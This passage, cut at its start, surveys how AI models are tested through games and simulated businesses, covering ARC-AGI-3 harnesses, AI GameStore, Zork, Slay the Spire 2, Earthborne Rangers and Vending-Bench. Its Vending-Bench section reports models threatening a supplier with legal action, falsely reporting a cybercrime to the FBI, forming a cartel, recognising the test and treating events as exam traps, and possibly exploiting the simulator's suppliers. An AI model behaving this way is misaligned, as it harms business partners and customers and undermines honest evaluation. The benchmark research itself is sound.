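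The method failed at gin rummy, whose scoring has several stages. After 500 calls, the open-deck programs still predicted only about three-quarters of new moves, and the agent lost points on average against a player that picked legal moves at random. It still counts as beating Gemini, because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the matches. The headline claim that the method matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games therefore includes gin rummy, which neither could play well.

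### What happens to the practice?

Once a model has written the game, an RL agent can practise inside the program without touching the real game. Lehrach and colleagues trained PPO agents this way for 10 million steps against an opponent that moved at random. In the games without hidden information, the PPO agents generally lost to tree search using the same program. In Connect Four, the PPO agent beat Gemini in 92% of matches when it moved first and 2% when it moved second, probably because random opponents had taught it little about defence. In the hidden-information games it beat tree search in two and lost in two. (The researchers left out gin rummy because the program was so poor.)

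A model that writes the game as a program needs less experience of the real game. Lehrach and colleagues needed five recorded matches and a few calls to a language model, whereas a gg-bench agent practises for a million timesteps. But playing with the program can require much more simulated experience. In most of the games, each of the 1,000 simulations per move evaluates a new position by playing it out at random ten times, for up to 10,000 playouts per move. An agent that makes 15 moves in a match, with playouts of 20 moves each, simulates about three million moves, more than the gg-bench agent's entire training.

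If the tester already has the game's code, practice in the real game takes about as few resources as simulated practice, so an RL agent may as well train on the real game. Replacing real actions with simulated ones matters when real actions are scarce or use a lot of resources. ARC-AGI-3 limits real actions by design, since its score counts them and ignores simulated ones.

The trained agent has its own advantages. After training, it chooses each move in one quick pass through a network, while tree search must be rerun every turn. The agent also needs no written rules, so it can learn games that are difficult to describe in code. Lehrach and colleagues leave games with visual interfaces or free-form text to future work.

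### Teaching a small model to write games

Lehrach and colleagues relied on a leading commercial model and repeated repairs. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which has only three billion parameters, to write a working program without repairs. They collected 30 games and had Gemini 3 Pro write and correct a reference program for each.

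The small model first learned to imitate the reference programs. Then it wrote several programs for the same game, an automatic checker scored them, and reinforcement learning made the better ones more likely. Unlike a game-playing agent, which is rewarded for winning, the model was rewarded only for describing the game correctly.

The checker first looks for missing functions and code that won't run. It then plays 100 random matches to catch crashes and contradictions, such as a finished game that still offers legal moves. A program could pass these tests and still implement the wrong game, so the checker also checks it against about five short scenarios per game, which a leading model wrote from the rules. For games with hidden information, it tests whether invented histories agree with what the player saw.

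Imitation mainly helped the small model produce valid code, and RL helped it follow the rules. Games with hidden information remained difficult. The scenarios are a weak point because the model that writes them could misread a rule, and the checker would then reward the same misreading. Serapio and colleagues also include the four games that Lehrach and colleagues invented, which shows that new games can quickly become training material.

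### Harnesses on the public games

ARC-AGI-3 gives no rules, so a model that writes the game as a program has to infer them from its own moves. Many developers have built harnesses around this idea. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists their self-reported results on the 25 public games. The table also includes AVO, based on NVIDIA's own account.

| System | Main method | Score on public games | Reported cost |
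|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | One long conversation per game, plus a program of the game when planning needs it | 100.0% | $2,986 |
| AVO | Direct play, with a lasting memory and a supervisor | 100.0% | — |
| Retrodict | A log of every frame, which each proposed rule must explain | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | A program of the game, which the agent verifies and plans with | 99.0% | $400 |
| OPINE-World | One agent plays while another rewrites and attacks the program | 78.4% | $1,040 |
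| Read-Grep-Bash | Search and Python scripts over the game's log | 50.2% | — |
| DreamTeam | Six agents share a program of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |

These systems date from March to the summer of 2026 and use different models, so the table can't rank the methods. It does show that a program of the game is neither necessary nor enough for a high score. NVIDIA chose not to build its system around one, while DreamTeam had one and finished last of the seven. Retrodict adopts the practice of checking a theory against everything that has happened so far, which may provide much of the benefit. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, Sergey Rodionov, who also built baseline1, concedes that an earlier agent combined a program, regular simplification and exact replay of past moves, so it was unclear what had produced the score.

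Schema's announcement reports 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the same games with OpenAI's memory settings, so those settings alone can't explain Schema's result. The difference must come from Schema's other features or from looser limits on the run.

NVIDIA's headline claim that AVO raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% compares scores on different games. The 30% is ARC Prize's score for the model on the semi-private set, and AVO has played only the public set. NVIDIA warns in its post against attributing the difference to AVO. AVO finished all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions, about a tenth fewer than the same model needed in Han and colleagues' harness.

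PRO-LONG, another harness, keeps the full history in a log outside the conversation and lets the model search it with code. Strands Agents uses this design in its software kit for building agents and reports a score of 99.95% on the 25 public games, for which its agent wrote 734 scripts. According to Strands Agents, the PRO-LONG research found that the design used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens than the specialised harnesses Schema and WorldModeler, at similar scores.

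### Do they work on hidden games?

A harness can score well on the public games because its author has studied them. ARC Prize demonstrated this by scoring 95.3% with its own Human Intelligence Harness, which it describes as having the maximum human intelligence built in.

ARC Prize's main evidence comes from the Duke University harness, which lets a model write and run Python as it plays. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game, but the model scored 0% on an unfamiliar one. The high score shows that it could read the grid and use the controls, so an inability to do either doesn't explain the 0%. ARC Prize concludes that the hand-made strategies did not transfer. But two games chosen for their contrast can't show how often such strategies fail to transfer.

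The 2026 ARC Prize contest is a better test because it scores entries on fully private games. The rules require open-source code and bar internet access, so entrants can't use GPT or Claude. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in June with The Duck, a harness that runs the language model Qwen 3.6. According to ARC Prize, the harness turns the position into Python variables, and the model reasons, runs code, acts and looks at the result. The model can view the board as an image or as text, or zoom in on one region. When the conversation gets too long, the harness drops the oldest messages.

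Tufa Labs found that its model did worse with hand-made tools and better when it improvised its own. The team credits its gains to images and better models. The other two milestone winners had their models choose moves without writing code, and the third-placed team got its best run with most of the components it had built switched off. That team's developer also found that results on public games did not predict private leaderboard results well.

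Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the whole ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. A press release from the runner-up, the Fields Model team, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), says that 4,923 teams took part and that Fields Model finished 1.40 points behind Tufa and 11.86 ahead of NVIDIA's NVARC3. Those margins imply scores of 71.16% for Fields Model and 59.30% for NVARC3.

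These are high scores for models that must run offline within the contest's compute limits. Tufa's score is higher than GPT-6 Astra's with the standard harness, although the games were different. The contest shows that a complete system can carry over to games its developers have never seen, but not how much of that is due to the harness, since entrants can also train their models on similar games beforehand.

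### Whose ability is it?

ARC Prize objects to custom harnesses because a score may reflect the harness author's understanding of the games. In the five-cell game above, the difficult step was to suspect that the yellow mark was a key. If the harness came with a routine for finding keys and doors, its author would have taken that step for the model, but the score would look the same as if the model had taken it itself.

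Within a day of the launch, critics objected to excluding harnesses. In the forum thread *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026), about a harness by the company Symbolica, the user falcor84 argued that a harness fitted too closely to the public games should lose points on the hidden ones, so there is no need to exclude it. In another copy of the thread, osti pointed out that chat products such as ChatGPT and Gemini already call tools while they answer. People use tools too. Programmers who have to understand an unfamiliar system often write a small simulation of it, and they still get credit for the result.

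falcor84's test would catch a harness that contains solutions to particular games. It wouldn't catch one whose author had worked out in advance what ARC-AGI-3 games generally require, since the hidden games share a format and a style with the public ones. The argument from tools is stronger, but ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no code interpreter, or even a scratch pad. A model with a sandbox is therefore playing under different conditions from the people who set its baseline. Testers could fix this by giving some people a laptop.

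Who wrote the useful code, and when, matters most. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, where the model could run code. In tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding routes, then added one for combat, one for the guards' patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. These programs are specific to the game, but the model wrote them during play, so they are good evidence of its own ability to use tools.

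AVO is harder to classify. NVIDIA developed it to speed up code that runs on graphics processors, and it once worked on that task for seven days and tried more than 500 approaches. Its memory and supervisor were therefore not made for puzzles, but the part that connects it to the games borrows from a harness that Han and colleagues designed for ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize expects models to absorb the best ideas from harnesses, as they did with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. This may already have partly happened, since GPT-6 Astra got its near-perfect score with the provider adapter without a code sandbox. A sandbox can hardly improve on that score, so measuring what programming adds now requires games that demand deeper planning.

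## Do the results hold for the video games people play?

GPT-6 Astra earned its near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3 by solving small puzzles that change only when the player moves. Many commercial video games keep running while the player thinks. The player also has to make sense of a busy picture and may need dozens of hours of practice to play well. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simplified versions of 100 popular games, and the best model reached about 8% of the human score.

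Ying and colleagues want to measure general intelligence across all the games that people could invent and enjoy, which they call the Multiverse of Human Games. They weight each game by how likely people are to create it and pass it on, whereas Legg and Hutter gave more weight to environments with short descriptions. Ying and colleagues argue that people design games as small-scale practice for real activities, so popular games should together require most of the skills that people need.

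### Rebuilding a hundred popular games

Copyright, incompatible devices and the models' slow responses make it hard to test models on commercial games, so Ying and colleagues had a language model write imitations. They started with the top 100 games in each of five App Store categories in 15 countries, and added 500 independent games from the online shop Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then selected those that a person could play within a few minutes, would work in JavaScript, had a measurable score and needed no specialised knowledge.

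Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a version of each remaining game from a description. Every version had to use only the keyboard, allow pausing and include several levels. A language model wrote scripts that simulated play and fixed the bugs they found. A researcher then played the game and typed complaints, and the model revised the code. This took 4.7 rounds on average, and about half an hour per game in all. Players can also suggest new mechanics to produce variants. Ying and colleagues published ten of the games and kept 90 private.

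The imitations are fairly faithful. In a separate study, 25 people played a public game and then watched a clip of the original. They rated the mechanics 86 out of 100 for similarity, compared with 17 for a clip of an unrelated game. But a close copy of a popular game isn't entirely new to a model trained on text about the original, or to a person who has played it.

For the human baseline, 106 people each played ten games for two minutes each, with no second session. About ten people tried each game. The seven models also had two minutes of game time, but the game paused after every second of play. During each pause, the model received a description of the game, recent screenshots, its recent actions and its own notes. It then chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second.

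### What a score of 8% means

In each game, a model's score is a percentage of the median human score, with a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10,000. The overall result is the geometric mean of these scores, which for 100 games is the hundredth root of their product. GPT-5.2 came first with 8.3%, and Qwen-3-VL-32B last with 4.7%. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant.

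A geometric mean gives a lot of weight to complete failures. Suppose a model gets the minimum score of 1 in 35 games and 25, a quarter of the human score, in the other 65. Its geometric mean is about 8, while its ordinary average is nearly 17. The geometric mean also depends on the minimum chosen. If the minimum were 0.1, the same play would give a geometric mean of under 4.

The real results resemble this example. In 30–40% of the games, the models scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the others they scored 10–30%, and in a few easy ones they beat the median person. The abstract says that the best models scored under 10% of the human average on most games, but the 8% is an average over all the games, and few individual scores are close to it. The models also took 12 to 20 times as long as people, but because of the pauses, this didn't directly lower their scores.

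To find out where models failed, three of the researchers rated each game from 0 to 5 on how much it required each of seven skills. The table groups 98 of the games by their most important skill.

| Most important skill | Games | Models' score, as a percentage of human |
|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 17 | 15.5 |
| Coordination in space and time | 38 | 8.3 |
| Physical reasoning | 6 | 6.9 |
| No single skill | 29 | 4.7 |
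| Learning how the game works | 3 | 4.2 |
| Planning | 4 | 3.6 |
| Social reasoning | 1 | 3.4 |

Ying and colleagues name memory, planning and learning how a game works as the models' main weaknesses. The evidence on memory is weak, since no game depended mainly on it and the average memory rating was 0.2. If the ratings are whole numbers, at most 20 games required any memory. The evidence is stronger that models came close to people only in games that relied heavily on a single skill, and did much worse when they had to combine several.

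These models date from 2025, and scores for the leading models of late 2026 don't seem to be available. The newest result is for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 12.5% on the ten public games when run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Opus 4.5 scored 5.9% on the same games in the standard harness. Ying and colleagues present this as a check on the harness, but the model changed too, and ten games are so few that the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2% to 17%. The ranking of the seven original models closely matched a general index of AI ability (a rank correlation of 0.94), so newer models would probably do better, though the correlation doesn't show by how much.

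### The case against every current method

Julian Togelius of New York University co-authored the 2011 proposal to measure intelligence through games. In 2026, he and his colleagues argued more broadly that each of the main approaches to playing games fails for a different reason, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*.

RL agents overfit, so moving objects or changing colours on the screen can make a trained agent useless. The failures on unfamiliar Chomp boards and Atari modes support this. RL agents also usually need far more practice than people, though the gap is smaller in one example from Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. An agent rewarded for curiosity may need four million keyboard actions, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game, whereas people usually grasp new mechanics in under ten hours. The agent takes about four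 times as long, and finishing a game is a higher standard than grasping its mechanics.

Planners are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models can now write the simulation themselves, as Lehrach and colleagues showed with board games. This helps with games that have simple rules, but much less with commercial video games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote playable imitations of 100 commercial games, but an imitation can be playable without being accurate enough for planning. If the birds in an imitation of Angry Birds flew slightly too far, a planner that relied on it would miss its targets in the real game.

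Togelius and colleagues write that a language model facing an unseen game will meet with "almost certain failure". In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius is blunter about the models tested on his group's benchmark: "They absolutely suck. All of them." His verdict is harsher than the group's GVGAI-LLM results, in which Li and colleagues found that o3-mini beat both RL agents on average. The claim that language models will almost certainly fail at unseen games was no longer true in general by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra finished nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games without instructions. Those games are untimed puzzles, however, so the claim may still hold for the games that people buy.

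Togelius and colleagues propose a test that would settle this. A system would have to learn to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store, with no earlier training on them and no more practice than a person needs, which is perhaps tens of hours for a skilled player. *Language and Thought* (2025) says that passing nearly the same test would refute its claim about the limits of game-playing systems. It reported that no system that learns this quickly existed as of May 2025.

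Togelius and colleagues make an exception for programming, which they compare to a game with clear rules and immediate feedback. They argue that models do well at it because developers have trained them heavily on it. If they are right, models should play well-documented games better than new ones.

### An old game and a new one

Zork, a text adventure from 1977, is very well documented. The player reads descriptions of rooms, types commands such as "go north", and collects treasures from an underground empire. In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) tested versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 40 runs of up to 500 moves each. On average, they earned less than 10% of the 350 possible points. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, reached about 75 points, or 21%. Neither the advice from the game's original manual nor extended thinking made a noticeable difference.

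Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech says in IBM's *Classic text games are the new frontier for AI benchmarking* that Zork is almost certainly in most models' training data. Claude wrote that the game's maze "has a specific solution", but didn't produce it. It tried to mark its path by dropping objects, which is a standard way to map a maze whose rooms have identical descriptions, though Gerrits doubts that a person would do this. Claude's mistake was to drop its lantern too, and it later walked into the dark without a light.

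ChatGPT's behaviour in Zork is harder to defend, because after opening the mailbox at the start of the game and taking out the leaflet, it came back several times to open the empty mailbox again. But Gerrits did not test human players, and each run ended when the character died. Beginners also die often in Zork, so nobody knows how far the models scored below a typical person's first attempt.

Slay the Spire 2 is a card game released in March 2026, too late to be in the training data of the models that played it. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes how a researcher who works on AI agents spent $100 and one night having Claude play the game. A program gave Claude the full state of the game as text, including the description of every effect, and Claude could keep notes from one run to the next.

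The first four runs used the Necrobinder, a new character with a skeletal companion called Osty. Damage from an enemy attack reduces the player's block first, then Osty's health, then the player's own health. If the player has 5 block and Osty has 8 health, the player loses 7 health from an attack that deals 20 damage. One of the starting cards also deals extra damage equal to Osty's health, so strengthening Osty improves both defence and attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never worked this out and never beat the first boss.

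Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the original game, and got deep into the second act. There it met a new boss that starts a countdown at four and adds Frantic Escape cards to the player's deck, each of which delays the countdown by one turn. There is a hint in the game that something will happen at zero. Opus decided, "I will not play Frantic Escape and instead observe what happens", and died four turns later. This showed what the countdown did but ended the run.

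The contrast between the two characters is weak evidence that models rely on familiar material, because there were only a few runs, Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder games, and one character may be harder. Sonnet's notes also led Opus to treat items from earlier runs as ones it still had. A better test would give the same model many runs with each character and compare its results with those of people who had played only the original Slay the Spire. The Shortcut reports that Claude Fable 5 completes Slay the Spire more consistently, but the report appears to be about the original game, so it doesn't help test whether models rely on familiar material.

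Zork fits the pattern less well. Models had far more text about it than about the Necrobinder and still made little progress, so documentation alone isn't enough in a long game where the player must keep track of places, objects and unfinished puzzles.

### Slow, short-sighted or forgetful?

A model can reason well about what it knows and still lose because it responds too slowly, misreads the screen or loses track of what has happened. The three tests differ in which explanations for a loss they rule out.

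| Test | What the model sees | Does the game wait? | What the model can look back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI GameStore | Screenshots | Pauses every second | Its notes, recent screenshots and actions |
| Zork | Text | Yes | The whole transcript of the run |
| Slay the Spire 2 | Structured text | Yes | Notes from this run and earlier ones |

A tester can measure the effect of slowness by running the same model with the clock stopped and with it running, as in the tests that Luo and colleagues describe. AI GameStore stops the clock, but a model still commits to a full second of key presses without seeing their effects, while people see 60 frames in that time. To check whether this explains the low scores, Ying and colleagues looked separately at games that need little coordination, such as puzzles. The models averaged between 5.9% and 8.2% on these games, about the same as overall, so slow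 reactions can't be the main cause. A more direct check would be to pause the fast games five times a second and see whether scores rise.

AI GameStore shows models only screenshots, so it can't rule out that they fail because they misread the images. Long Phan, the lead author of TextQuests, a benchmark of 25 text adventures, told IBM that the team chose text games because it is hard to tell visual understanding from reasoning in a game like Pokémon. A tester can also give a model the same position as an image and as text, although the format of the text affects the results, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Craftax. Or the tester can ask the model factual questions about a screenshot, such as where the enemies are, before it chooses a move.

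Memory is harder to isolate, since a model can have a fact in its transcript and still fail to use it. ChatGPT kept going back to the mailbox even though it had a record of emptying it. In Slay the Spire 2, Claude declined a choice of new cards, saw the offer still listed, and opened it again as though it were new, dozens of times. To find the cause, a tester could add a short list of established facts to the end of every prompt. If the model then stopped going back to the mailbox, it had been failing to find the fact in a long transcript. If it kept going back, the problem would be how it chose its actions.

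None of these explanations accounts well for Claude's neglect of Osty. The game waited for Claude to move, described the position in text, and showed the rule on every turn. The neglect is therefore better evidence of weak reasoning than anything in AI GameStore, even though it comes from one person's informal experiment. The next step would be to ask Claude how much damage gets past Osty in a given attack. If Claude answers correctly but still neglects Osty, it understands the rule but fails to plan with it.

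### Tens of hours with one game

The closest thing to the long test that Togelius and colleagues want uses a board game. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the research group Epoch AI tests whether models get better at an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An experienced player needs two to four hours for the section used in the test. Each model plays it ten times, which would take a person 20 to 40 hours. The score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that the model completes in the better of its last two playthroughs. The model has the rulebook but has to discover the objectives. When its history grows too long, a summary replaces it, and the model can keep specific details only by writing notes.

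At first, in mid-2026, the models' scores stayed roughly flat over repeated play and well below an expert's. Epoch AI then gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a guide with all the advice one experienced player could think of. With the guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, still far short of the expert's 20. Poor note-taking explained only part of the gap, because the models still played badly when given good notes.

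GPT-6 Astra did much better, partly by exploiting a card that let it avoid most of the game's problems with fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of one trick. GPT-6 Astra's published score comes from runs without the card. Epoch AI now reports that leading models score above the median human player on average and occasionally match the best one. The human group had only 13 players, who came from the benchmark creators' own networks, and some of them already knew the game.

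A high score could also come from playing well from the start, so Epoch AI compares each model's result after ten playthroughs with its result when it has only two. In the summer, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. This is evidence that language models can build up knowledge over long play, although their notes are still a crude way to do it. An outside audit found that models left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Scores also depend on the memory settings. Summarising the history sooner raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 12.

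Earthborne Rangers has no time pressure and requires almost no spatial reasoning, so it leaves out much of what makes video games hard for models. SIMA 2, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, handles some of these difficulties. It combines a game-playing agent with the company's Gemini language model and, according to Popular Science, can play 3D games it wasn't specifically trained on. Togelius and colleagues think such systems are still well behind people.

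Nobody appears to have run their test on the top 100 games. At 20 to 40 hours per game, it would take 2,000 to 4,000 hours of play for each model. A model as slow as those in AI GameStore would need 12 to 20 times as long, and could be tested only on games that the tester can pause.

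## Why propose profit as a test, and what do simulated businesses show?

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed giving an AI system $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million on an online shopping platform within a few months. The system would have to choose a product, deal with manufacturers, negotiate prices and run the advertising. People would do little more than open the bank account and sign the contracts.

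Profit has several advantages over a game as a test. A game's designer decides which moves exist and what counts as winning, whereas a seller has to decide what to sell. Profit also has no maximum, so the test can't hit a ceiling as ARC-AGI-3 did. Running a business takes months, which gives an agent many chances to fail. An agent that makes a ruinous mistake on one day in a hundred has only about a 3% chance of getting through a year without one. Memorising a winning strategy is little use in a real market, because a publicly known strategy attracts competitors, who drive the profit down. The tester also needs no answer key or panel of judges, because customers judge the business by spending their own money, and anyone can read the result in the bank balance.

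A single success could be luck, but the test is hard to repeat because every further attempt needs another $100,000 and several more months. The company Andon Labs has models start real businesses in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, but a simulated business is much easier to run many times. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a supermarket and vending machines. The oldest is Vending-Bench.

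### How Vending-Bench works

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts a language model in charge of one simulated vending machine. The model starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them. Each order must include the products, quantities, a delivery address and an account number. The goods reach a storage room a few days later. A second agent, which stands in for a human helper, moves them into the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the run ends early if the model can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

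GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using real information about each wholesaler. It also gives every product three hidden numbers: base sales, a reference price, and a price elasticity, which sets how strongly sales respond to the price. Each day the simulator starts from a product's base sales and adjusts them for the price, the day of the week, the month and the weather. A good variety of products raises sales, but too many can cut them by up to half. The simulator then adds random noise.

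In the first version, each run lasted at most 2,000 messages, and the score was the model's net worth, including unsold stock. The current version, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts a full simulated year and counts only the final bank balance, normally averaged over five runs. After running some real vending machines, Andon Labs also made the simulated business harder. Suppliers may quote absurd prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries can be late, a trusted supplier can close down, and customers can demand refunds at any time.

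### One pricing decision

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a can of soda has base sales of 10 a day, a reference price of $2.00 and an elasticity of −1.5, so that raising the price by 10% cuts sales by 15%. A simple formula of the kind the simulator uses is

sales = base sales × ( 1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price )

The agent knows none of these values. It has to try different prices and see what sells.

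| Price | Cans sold per day | Daily profit if a can costs $1.00 | Daily profit if a can costs $0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | 13.75 | $6.88 | $11.00 |
| $2.00 | 10 | $10.00 | $13.00 |
| $2.20 | 8.5 | $10.20 | $12.75 |
| $2.50 | 6.25 | $9.38 | $11.25 |

If an item costs $1.00, the best price is about $2.17, which earns 21 cents a day more than charging $2.00. Negotiating the supplier down to $0.70 while still charging $2.00 adds $3.00 a day. An agent that starts with a sensible price can therefore gain far more from bargaining than from perfecting its price.

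The season should affect how many cans the agent stocks more than what it charges for them. If a hot weekend doubles sales, it doubles them at every price, so the agent should keep its price the same unless the machine would sell out.

### The collapses of 2025

None of these decisions is difficult, but the models of early 2025 could not keep making them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, $2,218, but sold nothing in its worst run. Every model eventually stopped selling in at least some of its runs.

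Collapses usually began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. A supplier's email would give an expected arrival date, and on that morning the model would tell its helper to fill the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting would have solved the problem, but in Sonnet's shortest run the model decided that the business had failed and declared it closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had checked its storage only once and too early, threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice and demanded $30,926.50. In its worst run, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of calling them, and did so for about 1,300 messages until the run ended.

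Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up, then started to narrate its situation as a story. While doing so, it found that a delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It then filled the vending machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models failed because their memory filled up. The models could see only the last 30,000 tokens of their history, plus any notes they had saved. But the day the memory filled up had almost no relation to the day sales stopped (a correlation of 0.17 across nine models), and Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory. Nine averages are a small sample, but the individual runs also support the conclusion that full memory didn't cause the failures, since a model can misread a delivery date that is still in its memory.

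One person also played for five hours without preparation and finished with $844, more than every model except Sonnet and o3-mini. Backlund and Petersson expect that people would collapse less often than models, though their main evidence is that the participant thought bankruptcy very unlikely.

### Top scores and the $63,000 estimate

By late 2026, the leading models were completing the year and making a profit. The table lists some of their average balances in Vending-Bench 2 alongside their ARC-AGI-3 scores. Most of the balances come from Andon Labs. Those for Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 come from *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report on the mid-November standings by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

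| Model | Final balance | Share of $63,000 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | 12% | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% | 62.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% | — |

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 held the record at about $8,000. Andon Labs' trend line through successive record scores rises by $822 a month, though GPT-6 Astra beat Opus 5's score by more than $4,000 within about two months. Small differences mean little with so few runs. Andon Labs gives a margin of $2,094 either way for Opus 5, so Opus 5's lead over Opus 4.7 could easily be chance. Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over GPT-6 Astra is also smaller than GPT-6 Astra's margin of $1,074.

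Epoch AI reports that the $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn in a year. The best model earns about a quarter of that, but no published result shows a person earning close to $63,000 either. The one participant in the original study made $344 over 67 simulated days, a rate of about $1,900 a year. That person was still finding out what sold, so a longer run would surely have earned more per day. Even so, a typical person's first attempt might well earn less than GPT-6 Astra does.

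An agent could also earn more than $63,000. It could stock goods far more valuable than snacks, and because the suppliers are language models, it might persuade one to give its products away. A very high score could therefore come from exploiting the simulator, much as the attacker in the Go experiments beat KataGo without playing Go well.

### What earns the money?

Results on ARC-AGI-3 and the simulated vending business show that the two tests measure quite different things. Opus 4.7 could do almost nothing with ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzle games, yet it made nearly as much money as Opus 5 in the vending business. Fable 5.2 has the highest standard-harness score on the puzzles but came twelfth in vending. GPT-6 Astra does very well at both, so there may be some shared ability, but a model evidently doesn't need to be good at discovering hidden rules to run this business at a profit.

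Steady attention clearly separated good runs from bad ones in 2025. It still matters, since Andon Labs finds that the top models use their tools at the same rate all year. According to AI Engineer, which runs a conference for AI developers, benchmark co-creator Lukas Petersson treats sustained operation as central to the test and also asks whether skills models learn from training in programming carry over to business.

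Among models that can stay on task, bargaining probably accounts for much of the difference in profit. Andon Labs says the leaders also buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. An earlier model, GPT-5.1, trusted its suppliers too much and paid $2.40 for cans of soda, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. Fable 5.2 paid about 40% more than other models for the same goods, partly because it placed small orders that didn't qualify for wholesale discounts.

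Fable 5.2 also recognised the test. In its reasoning, it recalled from the published paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales. The simulation therefore lacks one of the main attractions of Suleyman's idea, because its rules stay the same and a model can read about them in advance. This knowledge should have helped, since a model that knows the form of the demand formula can estimate a product's best price after trying just two prices, ignoring noise. But Fable 5.2 also suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that customers' complaints were part of the exam. Andon Labs does list both among the benchmark's difficulties. The model became reluctant to take risks, which Andon Labs considers only part of the reason for its low score.

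General knowledge of retail is harder to separate from reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet noticed that sales rose at weekends, which the human player missed. It may have worked this out from its sales figures or already known what to look for. Such knowledge helps in the simulator because its customers behave roughly as one would expect real ones to. A tester could find out by changing their behaviour, for example by making them buy more cold drinks on rainy Mondays than on sunny Saturdays. A model that relied on what it had read would keep stocking up for the weekend, while one that learned from its own sales would soon stop.

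The benchmark tests adaptation to events, such as a late delivery, more than adaptation to new rules, because the equations that simulate customers stay the same all year. *AutoVend* also notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded. Some newer business simulations trace gains and losses to particular actions.

Like the ARC-AGI-3 score, the balance leaves out the cost of running the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that a simulated year cost $810 to run with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these costs shrinks GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381. Leaving them out is a strange choice for a test meant to measure profit, since GPT-6 Astra's bill is larger than the machine's daily fees for the whole year, which total $730.

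### Would a simple program do as well?

Neither Backlund and Petersson nor Andon Labs reports results for a fixed ordering rule or a trained RL agent in this simulator, and nobody else appears to have published any. The test therefore lacks the comparison with dedicated systems that gg-bench and Agentick provide.

A program that follows a fixed rule would be easy to write. Every Monday, it could send a standard email to a short list of suppliers, ordering enough of each popular product to bring its stock up to two weeks of average sales. It could charge twice the wholesale price. If this program finished the year with $10,000, most of the balances in the table would not be evidence of reasoning beyond what is needed to follow the rule. If it went bankrupt because a supplier cheated it, the models' profits would be more impressive.

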